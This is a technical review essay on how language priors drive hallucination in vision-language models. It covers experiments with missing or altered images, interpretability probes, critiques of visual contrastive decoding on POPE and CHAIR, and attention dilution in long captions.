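Removing the image is the most direct way to see a language prior. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that assume an image, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them with no image attached. They tested 2025 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described details of the missing images 90–100% of the time.

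The rates count every answer that, in GPT-5's judgment, neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. They also come from tests through the companies' APIs. The consumer versions mentioned the missing image more often, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment removed this difference.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four of the models on six standard benchmarks without the images or video frames. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, partly through lucky guesses and partly by using the text of the questions. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of the 1,730 questions correctly without images and 76.0% with them. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. To show how much can be inferred from text, the researchers trained a language model with three billion parameters on chest X-ray questions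 and answers, without the images. On a held-out test, it beat both the frontier models and human radiologists.

The language prior, p(y | text), changes with whether the wording of the prompt implies that an image is there. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image had been removed and that it should guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when it received the same questions with no image and no warning. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects. A researcher who measures the prior with a "please guess" prompt may therefore underestimate it.

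These results show what a model writes when it has no image to counter the prior. They don't show that it ignores an image it receives, nor do Asadi and colleagues claim this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. Because a question's wording can reveal its label, they paraphrased each question four times and paired versions with opposite labels about the same image.

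Linear probes on the residual stream partly distinguished the two kinds. On questions about radiology images, they reached 75% for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the response text reached 62% and 59%. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert medical questions, the margin for Ovis was barely more than a point (68% against 67%). Probes on the difference between activations with and without the image did far better, reaching up to 97%, but they had an advantage because the labels came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

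The vision encoder and projector carried no detectable signal. This was inevitable for the matched pairs, because both questions in a pair are about the same image and the encoder does not receive the question as input.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that the label covers two different processes. In one, the model answers from the text without using visual representations. In the other, it builds up false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. As evidence, they measure how much the question helps by taking the log probability of the correct answer given the question and subtracting its log probability given only "What is the answer?". For Ovis, this index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question roughly tripled the probability of the right answer, but it averaged −0.41 on the radiology questions. Text alone therefore can't easily explain the mirage-like radiology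 answers. They call the division a hypothesis and did not test it by changing activations.

### Visual evidence that loses to the prior

Strictly speaking, a prior overrides the image only if the model has registered the relevant evidence. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this using captions with a missing word. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, "volleyball" is the likely word.

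Researchers collected cases where a model's text-only answer was wrong and divided them by whether the model corrected itself when given the image. They then asked simpler questions about the same images. In the cases where the model kept its wrong word, four models still recognized the right activity or object 64–93% of the time ("Is soccer being played in the image?") and correctly identified who was doing what 74–89% of the time. But when asked about the tempting alternative, with questions such as "Are the women playing volleyball?", they correctly rejected it in only 16–30% of these cases, compared with 53–61% of the cases they had corrected.

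The model therefore had access to much of the evidence it needed, at least when a question pointed to it. However, a general tendency to answer yes would also lower scores on the last kind of question, where the correct answer is always no. That tendency is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two groups, since both received the same kind of question.

Fang and colleagues also scored each prior by how strongly the text-only model preferred its own wrong word ŵ to the correct word w:

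prior score = p(ŵ | text) / (p(ŵ | text) + p(w | text))

Across 2,839 items, all five models tested gave fewer correct completions when the score was higher. Completions were more often correct when the caption already expressed more of the relevant visual cues, except in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the relationship was close to zero. These findings are also correlations. The volleyball in the example is in the picture, but it is attached to the wrong people, which is a different error from naming an object that isn't there.

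### Images that contradict stored knowledge

Experiments with altered images suggest instead that the image is stronger than the language prior. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured familiar objects and changed their relative sizes, producing images such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. They asked LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, all with about seven billion parameters, either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" When asked about "this" object, all three models gave the colour or size in the picture more than 80% of the time. The image also often overrode the prior when the question was about "most" objects and the prior was the right answer. The models gave the normal colour only 38–47% of the time when shown a recoloured object, compared with 84–87% when shown an unaltered picture.

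Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer to see when this happens. In LLaVA-NeXT, "red" typically gained probability in the middle to late layers, and "blue" overtook it near the end. They conclude that predictions start from priors and shift towards the image.

The pattern is not consistent across models. The image-based and knowledge-based answers changed places at least once in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour examples, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. When Janus-Pro did switch, it moved towards the normal colour slightly more often than away from it. Steering vectors computed from the two prompts turned 90–94% of knowledge-based colour answers into image-based ones, but only 46–57% of image-based answers into knowledge-based ones.

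Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used the same colour images but reached a different conclusion about the order. They ran each model twice on the blue strawberry, asking once what colour it is "here" and once what colour a strawberry is "usually". They then copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other, layer by layer, and recorded the first layer at which this changed at least half of the answers. In the table, a "visual patch" copies from the "here" run into the "usually" run, and a "knowledge patch" does the reverse.

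| Model | Correct "usually" answers with altered image (%) | First layer, visual patch | First layer, knowledge patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 32.4 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 44.6 | 31 | 40 |

The visual patch took effect 3 to 19 layers earlier in every model. Lietzow and colleagues infer that the model establishes the visual answer first and that stored knowledge has to displace it later.

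They also found a small set of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, that help determine whether a model answers from prior knowledge or from the image. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero switched 68–96% of the knowledge-based answers to the colour in the image, but changed at most 7.5% of the image-based answers. The effect was in the same direction on a second set of odd images that wasn't limited to colours, though that set had only 17 to 33 usable examples per model.

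The two accounts of timing can both be correct, because a logit-lens reading leaves out what the later layers do with a vector, while patching includes it. A vector at layer 12 could already determine that the model will report the colour in the picture, even though the logit lens still ranks "red" first and does not yet show "blue" at that layer.

An early patch might transfer the instruction to report what is visible, rather than a colour, because both runs have the same image and differ only in the question. Later layers could then fetch the colour from the image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry they found may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts. When they kept the prompt fixed and varied the image, the heads they had identified mattered more for visual answers. Removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of these answers, so reporting the right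 colour from the image depends at least partly on a few heads.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had models continue sentences, a task closer to captioning. Given only the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. When the researchers added a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" led with 26%. The image's contribution to "moon" was log(0.17/0.78), or about −1.5. In Gemma 3, Google's open model, "moon" fell from 100% to 0.02%, a contribution of about −8.5. Across more than 430 examples per model, the continuation based on common knowledge remained more likely than the one matching the image in only about a quarter.

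Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each head and picked out the 20 heads that most favoured the common-knowledge word and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture. Both groups were concentrated in the last layers. At the final position in LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favouring the picture gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the heads favouring common knowledge and an average of 22% across all heads. Feed-forward layers tended to support common knowledge. Reweighting the attention of the selected heads shifted the model's answers towards the picture or towards common knowledge, so these heads influence the answers as well as correlating with them.

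When an image conflicts with a language prior, models do not always follow the image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that InternVL2-8B, an open model, gave the colour in the picture a higher final score than the object's usual colour in only 58% of cases, compared with 87% for the 26-billion-parameter version. The study found that the models had encoded the visual information clearly even when their answer followed the prior.

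### Why an absent object is harder to rule out

A model can correctly call a strawberry blue, despite having learned to expect red, and still mention a fork that isn't in the image. A likely reason is that the two images provide different kinds of evidence. A blue strawberry fills many patches with blue, but no single patch shows that a fork is absent. The model has to infer that from the lack of fork-like features anywhere in the image, and a real fork might be small or half hidden. This is an interpretation, since none of these studies compares attributes that contradict the prior with absent objects while holding the strength of the prior constant.

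Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a model detects a fork in 70% of pictures that have one and 5% of pictures that don't. Detecting no fork then lowers the odds of a fork by a factor of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If the odds based on the text were 8:1 in favour of a fork, they are still about 2.5:1, so the model mentions a fork even when there isn't one. Suppose the model also registers blue for 90% of blue strawberries and 1% of red ones. Registering blue shifts the odds towards blue by a factor of 90, enough to outweigh a prior of 50:1 for red. On this account, models should hallucinate small and easily hidden objects more often than large ones with an equally strong prior.

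Golovanevsky and colleagues also used images of single objects on white backgrounds and asked about the objects by name, whereas captioning models hallucinate objects, such as a fork, in cluttered scenes without being asked about them.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) comes closer to testing absence. It uses pictures of things with an essential part removed, and current models consistently described the part as present. This fits the idea that absence is weak visual evidence. But the models still performed poorly when they were given a simulated perfect object detector's report that the part was missing, so weak visual evidence can't fully explain why the prior overrides the image.

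Attribute errors may need yet another explanation. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined 10,791 cases in which a model was asked a yes-or-no question about an attribute, such as colour or material, and the correct answer was no. The signal from the image predicted the model's false yes answers better than the prior (its preference for yes without a real image) did. The prior helped predict errors about colour, but not about material. The image's contribution often favoured the wrong answer, and a weaker prior would not have corrected it.

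*DO-Bench* (2026) already provides a suitable design for separating these causes for objects. It keeps the image fixed and strengthens the contextual prior in steps, asking about one object that is present and one that is absent. Adding a visibly contradicted attribute to the same series would show whether it takes a stronger prior to make a model call a blue strawberry red than to make it report a fork that isn't there.

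## What contrastive decoding shows about language priors

If a language prior leads a model to describe objects that aren't in the image, subtracting the prior should reduce hallucination. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, built a decoding method on this idea and reported large gains, which they attributed to reducing the prior's influence. Later studies traced most of those gains to other causes.

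### How visual contrastive decoding works

At every step, the method runs the model once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The prompt and the text so far are the same in both runs. Leng and colleagues expected the noisy image to leave the model with little except its prior. When they showed a model a black banana, for example, "yellow" and "green" gained on "black" as they added noise. The method scores each possible next word y as

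score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | real image) − α · logit(y | noisy image)

where α sets the strength of the contrast. Leng and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose a user asks whether there is a fork in an image that has none. With the real image, the model gives "yes" a score of 1.0 and "no" a score of 0.8, so it wrongly answers yes. With the noisy image, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The combined scores are

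yes: 2 × 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5

no: 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1

and the answer flips to no.

Subtraction can also make absurd words more likely, because the noisy run still follows grammar and common sense, and subtracting it penalizes words that fit them. A plausibility rule therefore discards every word whose probability with the real image is less than β times that of the most likely word. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1. In the fork example, "yes" is at 55% and "no" at 45%, so the cut-off is 5.5% and both answers stay.

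If the second run had no image, as in the related method M3ID, the score would be log p(y | image, text) plus α times the image's contribution to y (ignoring a constant that is the same for every word). In the earlier example of the table set with plates, the image shifted the odds towards "napkin" by a factor of 4, but "fork" still led by 2:1. Contrastive decoding with α = 1 would apply that factor again, so "napkin" would lead by 2:1.

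Contrastive decoding works only if the image provides evidence against the language prior. If the image has no effect on the model's prediction, the contrast won't change it, and if the encoder mistakes a spoon for a fork, the contrast makes the error worse. Even an ideal version of the method would therefore leave some errors caused by the prior.

### The reported gains

Leng and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on POPE with LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. It raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points and F1 by up to 7.4 over ordinary sampling. They concluded that the method counteracts language priors and the object associations models learn from training data.

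For LLaVA-1.5, however, most of the improvement came from questions about objects that were present. On COCO's random split, recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, while precision slipped from 92.1% to 91.4%. These figures imply that the rate of false yes answers to questions about absent objects rose from 6.2% to 7.8%. On the adversarial split, it rose from 14.8% to 21.5%. LLaVA-1.5 therefore hallucinated more objects with contrastive decoding, but its accuracy improved because it missed fewer real ones. InstructBLIP did improve as intended, with its rate of false yes answers on the random split falling from 17.8% to 10.3%.

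### Answer balance and sampling

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) explained the rise in yes answers by looking at the noisy run on its own. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. Half the correct answers in each split are yes.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy decoding | COCO random: accuracy (%) | COCO random: yes answers (%) | GQA adversarial: accuracy (%) | GQA adversarial: yes answers (%) |
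|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Noisy-image run alone | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |

With the noisy image, the model mostly answers no, apparently because it can't see the object. Subtracting the noisy-image scores therefore pushes the final answer towards yes. Suppose the scores for "yes" and "no" are 0.8 and 1.0 with the real image and 0.5 and 1.5 with the noisy one. Doubling the real-image scores and subtracting the noisy ones gives 1.1 and 0.5, so the answer flips from no to yes whether or not the object is there. This helps on the COCO split, where the model says no too often, and hurts on the GQA split, where it already says yes too often.

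The form of the question may explain why noise seems to have the opposite effect in the black banana example. A question about a banana's colour presupposes a banana, so a model that can't see it defaults to yellow, whereas "Is there a fork?" allows the model to answer no. The prior can still produce a yes for very common objects, as in Huang and colleagues' test with pure noise.

Yin and colleagues tested whether a shift towards yes was enough to explain the gains by trying two crude substitutes that use no second image. The first added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the second changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. On the COCO random split, the first reached 87.6% and the second 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for contrastive decoding. The second also matched or beat contrastive decoding on this split for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat.

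The other cause is the plausibility rule. On yes-or-no questions, the rule with β = 0.1 removes the less likely answer whenever its probability is below about 9%. In one example, LLaVA gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% when asked about a cell phone that wasn't there. Sampling would produce that error 8.8% of the time, but with the rule the model always answers no, as it would with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding scores higher than sampling on POPE, with 87.1% against 83.6% on the COCO random split. A method that includes the rule therefore appears to improve on a sampling baseline even if its contrast has no effect.

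Yin and colleagues tested the rule alone, with sampling. On GQA's adversarial split, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, almost the same as the 76.4% for full contrastive decoding. On COCO's random split, accuracy was 85.4% with the rule alone and 87.8% with the full method, so the rule explains less than half of the full method's gain. The rest is consistent with the shift towards yes answers, which rose from 39.8% to 46.4% of the total.

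### Whether the contrast can tell real objects from absent ones

Overall accuracy can't show whether the contrast treats hallucinated and correct answers differently. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured this directly for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's 9,000 COCO questions. They took the questions that the model answered yes, 257 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly, and recorded how far the contrast moved each answer:

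shift = (yes − no, real image) − (yes − no, noisy image)

The average shift was +3.32 for wrong answers and +3.60 for correct ones, and 96.5% of the hallucinated answers moved further towards yes. A useful contrast would give wrong answers a negative shift. Ranking answers by their shift marked a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one 52.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The measurement was sensitive enough to detect a real difference, since the same figure rose to about 88% when Bendre and colleagues used a linear probe to build a shift that targeted absent objects.

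They also replaced the contrast with a single number added to every yes score. The best number raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, while visual contrastive decoding lowered it to 85.0%. The researchers picked that number using the test questions, which gave it an advantage. But applying visual contrastive decoding's average shift equally to every question still raised accuracy to 86.5%. Varying the shift from image to image made the results worse.

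### Captions

Captions test the contrast more fairly than yes-or-no questions do, because they have no balance of yes and no answers to correct. On 500 COCO images, Bendre and colleagues compared visual contrastive decoding with self-introspective decoding (SID), which gives its second run only the image tokens that received the least attention. Both methods use sampling and the plausibility rule. The table gives their CHAIRs scores.

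| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The rule alone beat visual contrastive decoding in every case, which suggests that the contrast cancelled some of the rule's benefit. Yin and colleagues also found that adding the contrast increased hallucination in captions, with both greedy decoding and sampling. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the gains in captions come from the rule, not the contrast.

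SID on LLaVA-1.5 may be an exception because it scored better than the rule alone. Bendre and colleagues looked at the ten most likely words at each step and checked which object words the contrast raised or lowered. On LLaVA-1.5, SID raised 58.7% of the real objects and lowered 61.2% of the hallucinated ones, as its designers intended. Visual contrastive decoding split both groups almost evenly, within about three points of 50%. In seven of the nine combinations of model and method, the contrast moved most real and most hallucinated objects in the same direction.

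It is harder to tell whether SID's selectivity improved the captions. When Bendre and colleagues replaced its contrast with random noise of similar size, CHAIRs was 51.5, almost the same as SID's 51.8. Random noise can't carry information about the image, and with 500 captions a CHAIRs value near 50 has a standard error of about two points, so the noise's apparent advantage over the rule alone (53.4) is probably due to chance.

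### A more favourable test

The strongest results for some kinds of contrast come from *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that replaces yes-or-no questions with multiple choice. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows a COCO image and offers five objects, only one of which is present. The four absent objects include one that often appears with something in the image and one that suits the scene as a whole. Because the model chooses among the options at the same position in the text, a general preference for yes can't help it. The benchmark also leaves out the plausibility rule.

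Chen and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding, SID and two other methods. In instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), the second run tells the model to act as a confused object detector. In AvisC, the second run keeps only image tokens with unusually high attention. For each question, the researchers checked whether the contrast raised the real object's score relative to the average score of the absent objects.

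| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Questions where the contrast favoured the real object (%) | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

Visual contrastive decoding again did worse than decoding without contrast, and strengthening the contrast made it worse still. The other three methods helped, although ICD lowered accuracy on both sizes of InstructBLIP. SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, which may be why a stronger contrast hurt its performance.

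These accuracies come from sampling, so part of the gain may again be the greedy-decoding effect. Suppose the second run's scores are all half the first run's. With α = 1, the combined scores are 1.5 times the originals. The options stay in the same order, but the leading one becomes more probable, so sampling picks it more often. The contrast then appears to favour the real object when the model already ranked it first. Comparing the results with greedy decoding on the same questions would show how many errors the contrast itself corrects.

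Chen and colleagues found that AvisC was the only one of the four methods to improve POPE answers both when the object was in the image and when it wasn't. It raised correct yes answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and cut false yes answers from 8.1% to 7.0%, again with sampling. When Bendre and colleagues ran the same model on POPE's COCO questions, greedy decoding alone gave 76.7% correct yes answers and 5.7% false ones.

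Success on multiple choice also did not carry over to captions. On AMBER, 48.0% of AvisC's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 46.4% without contrastive decoding and 39.0% for SID. This may be partly because AvisC changes the wording early in a caption, which affects the objects mentioned later.

### How supporters explain the limits

*CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the weakness of contrastive methods in captions. As a caption gets longer, the model's predictions with and without the image become more alike, so subtracting one from the other leaves little signal. The paper's method also removes important words from the second run's text, and it reports a 20% improvement in CHAIR scores. The growing similarity between predictions could explain why a contrast fades late in a caption, but not the POPE results, where the contrast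 acts on the first word of the answer and still pushes hallucinated answers the wrong way.

Other recent work still treats the subtraction as a remedy for priors. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) subtracts a prior estimated from the language model's early layers, before much image information has reached the text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes visual contrastive decoding as ensuring visual grounding.

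### What the failure implies for the language-prior account

Leng and colleagues' inference holds only if the noisy run brings out the prior behind the hallucination and subtracting that run reduces the error. On POPE, the first condition mostly failed for LLaVA-1.5. The noisy run was biased towards answering "no", while the errors to be corrected were false "yes" answers. Subtracting it therefore couldn't show the effect of a weaker prior.

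Yin and colleagues go further and dispute that dominant priors are the main cause of hallucination. They argue that models often fail to connect a word with what is in the image. In their example, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits, and as they added noise to the image, its answer fell to three, two and then none. The example shows that noise can hide objects, but it doesn't explain why the model answered four when the image was clear. The mistake also concerns the meaning of "uncut", so it is weak evidence about why models describe objects, such as forks, that aren't in the image.

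Contrastive decoding's benchmark gains no longer support the language-prior explanation. The evidence from missing images, incomplete captions and interventions on attention heads is unaffected, because none of it relied on this method. For a contrast to provide new evidence, researchers would first have to show that its second run favours the hallucinated object over the real alternatives. The full method would then have to beat both greedy decoding and a constant shift towards yes or no, without missing more of the objects that are present.

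## Why attention to the image shrinks as the answer grows

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, when the image receives a smaller share of the model's attention. A common explanation is that the model gradually stops attending to the image, but part of the decline occurs because attention is divided among more tokens as the answer grows. That part would occur even if the model treated the image the same way at word 500 as at word 1.

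### Dilution by the softmax

The softmax divides each token's unnormalized weight, exp(q · k_j / √d), by the sum over all tokens. After t generated tokens, the image attention share is therefore

share(t) = V / (V + P + G(t))

where V is the total weight of the image tokens, P that of the prompt tokens and G(t) that of the generated tokens. Every new word adds a positive amount to G(t), while the number of image tokens stays fixed.

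Suppose each of 576 image tokens has a weight of 1, and each of 60 prompt tokens and every generated token has a weight of 20. These weights are hypothetical, but a difference of only about 3 in the scores before the exponential produces a ratio of 20.

| Generated tokens | Total image weight | Total text weight | Image attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 576 | 1,200 | 32% |
| 200 | 576 | 5,200 | 10% |
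| 500 | 576 | 11,200 | 5% |

In this example, the image tokens keep their content and their weights, so the model hasn't forgotten the image. Their share of attention falls only because there is more text. In a real model, the query changes with every word, so V changes too. A head could offset the dilution by giving the image tokens higher scores whenever a word needs visual evidence.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, turned this argument into a theorem with two assumptions. The average weight of the text tokens never falls below some positive number μ, and the total weight of the image tokens never exceeds some number β. If t now counts all the text tokens, then

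share(t) ≤ β / (β + μt)

For large t, this upper limit falls in proportion to 1/t. But the limit can be far above the actual share. If an image token's weight could reach 50, β would be 28,800. With μ = 20, the limit would still be 74% after 500 text tokens and about 32% after 3,000. A model could therefore keep its image share steady through an ordinary caption without contradicting the theorem.

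Huang and colleagues measured this by asking Qwen3-VL-8B to describe COCO images for a blind painter, down to every brushstroke, without stopping before the token limit. The share of attention on the image fell roughly as 1/t. It fell most steeply in layers 8–27 of the model's 36, from above 10% to almost nothing. In the first eight layers, it stayed below 5% throughout.

The ratio of text weight to image weight rose linearly at first, as expected from dilution, then levelled off at nearly 100 to 1. The plateau doesn't fit the theorem's first assumption, because the average of a fixed total spread over more and more tokens approaches zero. The prompt is also extreme. Huang and colleagues chose it so that every word would require the image, but once the model has described the visible details, there may be little left in the image for it to use.

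Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, measured the decline in more ordinary captions. They had LLaVA-1.5 write 3,000 detailed descriptions and found that the image's share of attention fell sharply as the text grew. They argue that the growing number of text tokens can't be the only cause, because image tokens far outnumber them. This holds only if the two kinds of token have similar weights. If every token in the example had a weight of 1, the image's share would fall mildly over the first 200 words, from 91% to 69%. If each text token had a weight of 20 instead, it would fall from 32% to 10%. Comparing the average weight per token early and late in the caption would show whether anything besides dilution contributes.

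Jung and colleagues' visualizations also show attention falling on the relevant parts of the picture early in a caption. Later, more of it goes to irrelevant patches, often the same ones whatever the model is describing. This shift is harder to explain by dilution, which shrinks the shares of all image tokens by the same factor. Their method, SPARC, strengthens only the image tokens whose attention has just risen above its recent average, because strengthening all of them equally would also amplify the irrelevant patches.

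### A branch that text can't dilute

To counter dilution, Huang and colleagues add a small branch at three layers of the language model. The branch attends only to the image tokens, as Flamingo's cross-attention layers do, so its weights on the image sum to 1 however long the text gets. If dilution limits performance, the branch should help most with long answers. They tested this on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, and used Gemini 3 Flash to rate the difficulty of each question, since harder questions also get longer answers. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the original Qwen3-VL-8B in percentage points, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

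| Question difficulty | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | +4.0 (120) | +11.7 (192) | +15.7 (1,435) |
| Hard | +4.3 (198) | +6.0 (480) | +9.4 (3,971) |

The gains rise with length, but they don't follow dilution closely. For questions of medium difficulty, most of the increase comes between 120 and 192 tokens, a range over which the image share in the worked example would fall only from 14% to 10%. The model with the branch also had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the original lacked, which may have helped most with long answers.

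Averages over the paper's eight benchmarks separate the two effects better. The original model scored 66.7%. It scored 68.3% after the same training without the branch, and 69.0% with a branch of equal size that couldn't access the image tokens. The full version scored 71.5%, so access to the image added about 2.5 points. None of the eight benchmarks measures object hallucination.

### Distance between the words and the image

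Dilution raises the denominator of the image share. Positional encoding may also lower the numerator, by reducing the weights of image tokens that are far from the current word. LLaVA and many other models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair then contributes to the attention score

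|q| |k| cos(φ + (t − j)θ)

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two pairs, φ is the angle between them before rotation, t − j is the distance between the tokens and θ is the pair's rotation speed. For nearby tokens with similar queries and keys, most of the cosines are close to 1. At longer distances the fast pairs fall out of step and partly cancel, so the score tends to drop.

The drop is a tendency that a head can learn to avoid. In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair of dimensions rotates by one radian per token, while the slowest rotates by only about 0.0001 radians, which adds up to less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. A head that relies on the slow pairs can therefore match a word to an image token at almost any distance within a caption.

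Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, tested the effect of distance by training two versions of LLaVA. One received the image tokens in the usual order, from top left to bottom right, which puts the bottom of the picture nearest the question. The other received them in reverse. The researchers cut objects out of photographs, pasted them at different places on a template and asked each model whether the object was in the image.

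The usual version did better with objects in the lower part of the image, and the reversed version did better with objects in the upper part. Because the pattern flipped with the reading order, position in the sequence must matter. But distance from the question doesn't fully explain the results. In the usual version, the number of correct answers rose from 1,013 in the top left corner to 1,563 in the tenth of 12 rows, then fell to 1,154 in the bottom right corner, which is closest to the question.

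This experiment varied the distance between the image and the question, but the answer was always a single yes or no, so it doesn't show what happens as an answer gets longer. Because the object was always present, every error was a missed object rather than a hallucinated one.

Xing and colleagues shortened the distances by numbering the image tokens in square rings from the edge of the picture to the centre. All the tokens in a ring share a position, so a 24 × 24 grid takes up 12 positions instead of 576. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) keeps the positional decay but measures distance in horizontal and vertical steps across the image, because the usual numbering places vertical neighbours far apart.

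A LLaVA model trained with the rings hallucinated less in captions and named about as many real objects. CHAIRs fell from 46.2 to 43.0 (about 7%) with a limit of 512 tokens, and from 21.0 to 18.2 (about 13%) with a limit of 64. If growing distance were the main reason for late hallucinations, the long captions should have benefited more. However, the rings only bring the image closer by a fixed amount, and each new word still adds to the distance.

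The improvement on POPE is less certain. Accuracy on the random COCO split rose from 83.3% to 88.0%, but the 83.3% is Leng and colleagues' result with sampling, and LLaVA-1.5 already reaches 87.1% with greedy decoding.

*Seeing Far and Clearly* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to positional decay and "attention collapse", in which uninformative tokens draw a large share of attention. Its method, FarSight, changes the causal mask, the rule that stops each position from attending to later ones. Normally the mask excludes later positions from the softmax, so the remaining weights must sum to 1. FarSight gives the later positions low scores, includes them in the softmax and then sets their weights to zero. The later positions absorb some of the attention, so the remaining weights sum to less than 1. Positions further along the sequence have fewer later positions, which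 also gives the model information about absolute position.

Tang and colleagues report less hallucination on image and video benchmarks, but the mechanism can't directly reverse dilution. At any one step, the empty slots scale down the weights on image and text by the same factor. After 200 words in the worked example, text outweighs the image by about 9 to 1, and adding slots with a total weight of 1,000 wouldn't change that ratio. Any shift towards the image would have to come indirectly, through changes to the vectors that later layers use.

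### Attention and dependence

A small share of attention can affect the answer as much as a large one. If a head puts 5% of its attention on image tokens whose values would add 40 to a word's logit at full weight, those tokens add 2, the same as a 50% share on tokens whose values would add 4. The image can also affect the answer through text the model has already written. If the model writes "kitchen" based on the image, it can later attend to that word instead of the image tokens and still use information from the image.

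Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measured dependence on the image through the model's output. At each position they compared the probabilities p for the next token with the image and the probabilities q without it, keeping the text so far the same. Their measure is the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²)

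which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the earlier example of the table set with plates, where the image cut "fork" from 80% to 57%, the distance is 0.19.

In LLaVA's captions of COCO images, the image had less effect on later words, on average, than on earlier ones. Hallucinated objects were rare near the start of a caption and became more frequent later. Because both trends follow position in the caption, separate tests are needed to show whether low attention to the image causes the errors.

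The falling distance also has a harmless explanation. The run without the image still receives the caption so far, which the model wrote while it had the image. The more the caption contains, the better the text-only run can predict the rest. Favero and colleagues point out that once a model has written "Peanut bu", it can finish the word without the image. They also accept that low dependence on the image is no problem if the text already contains everything relevant from it.

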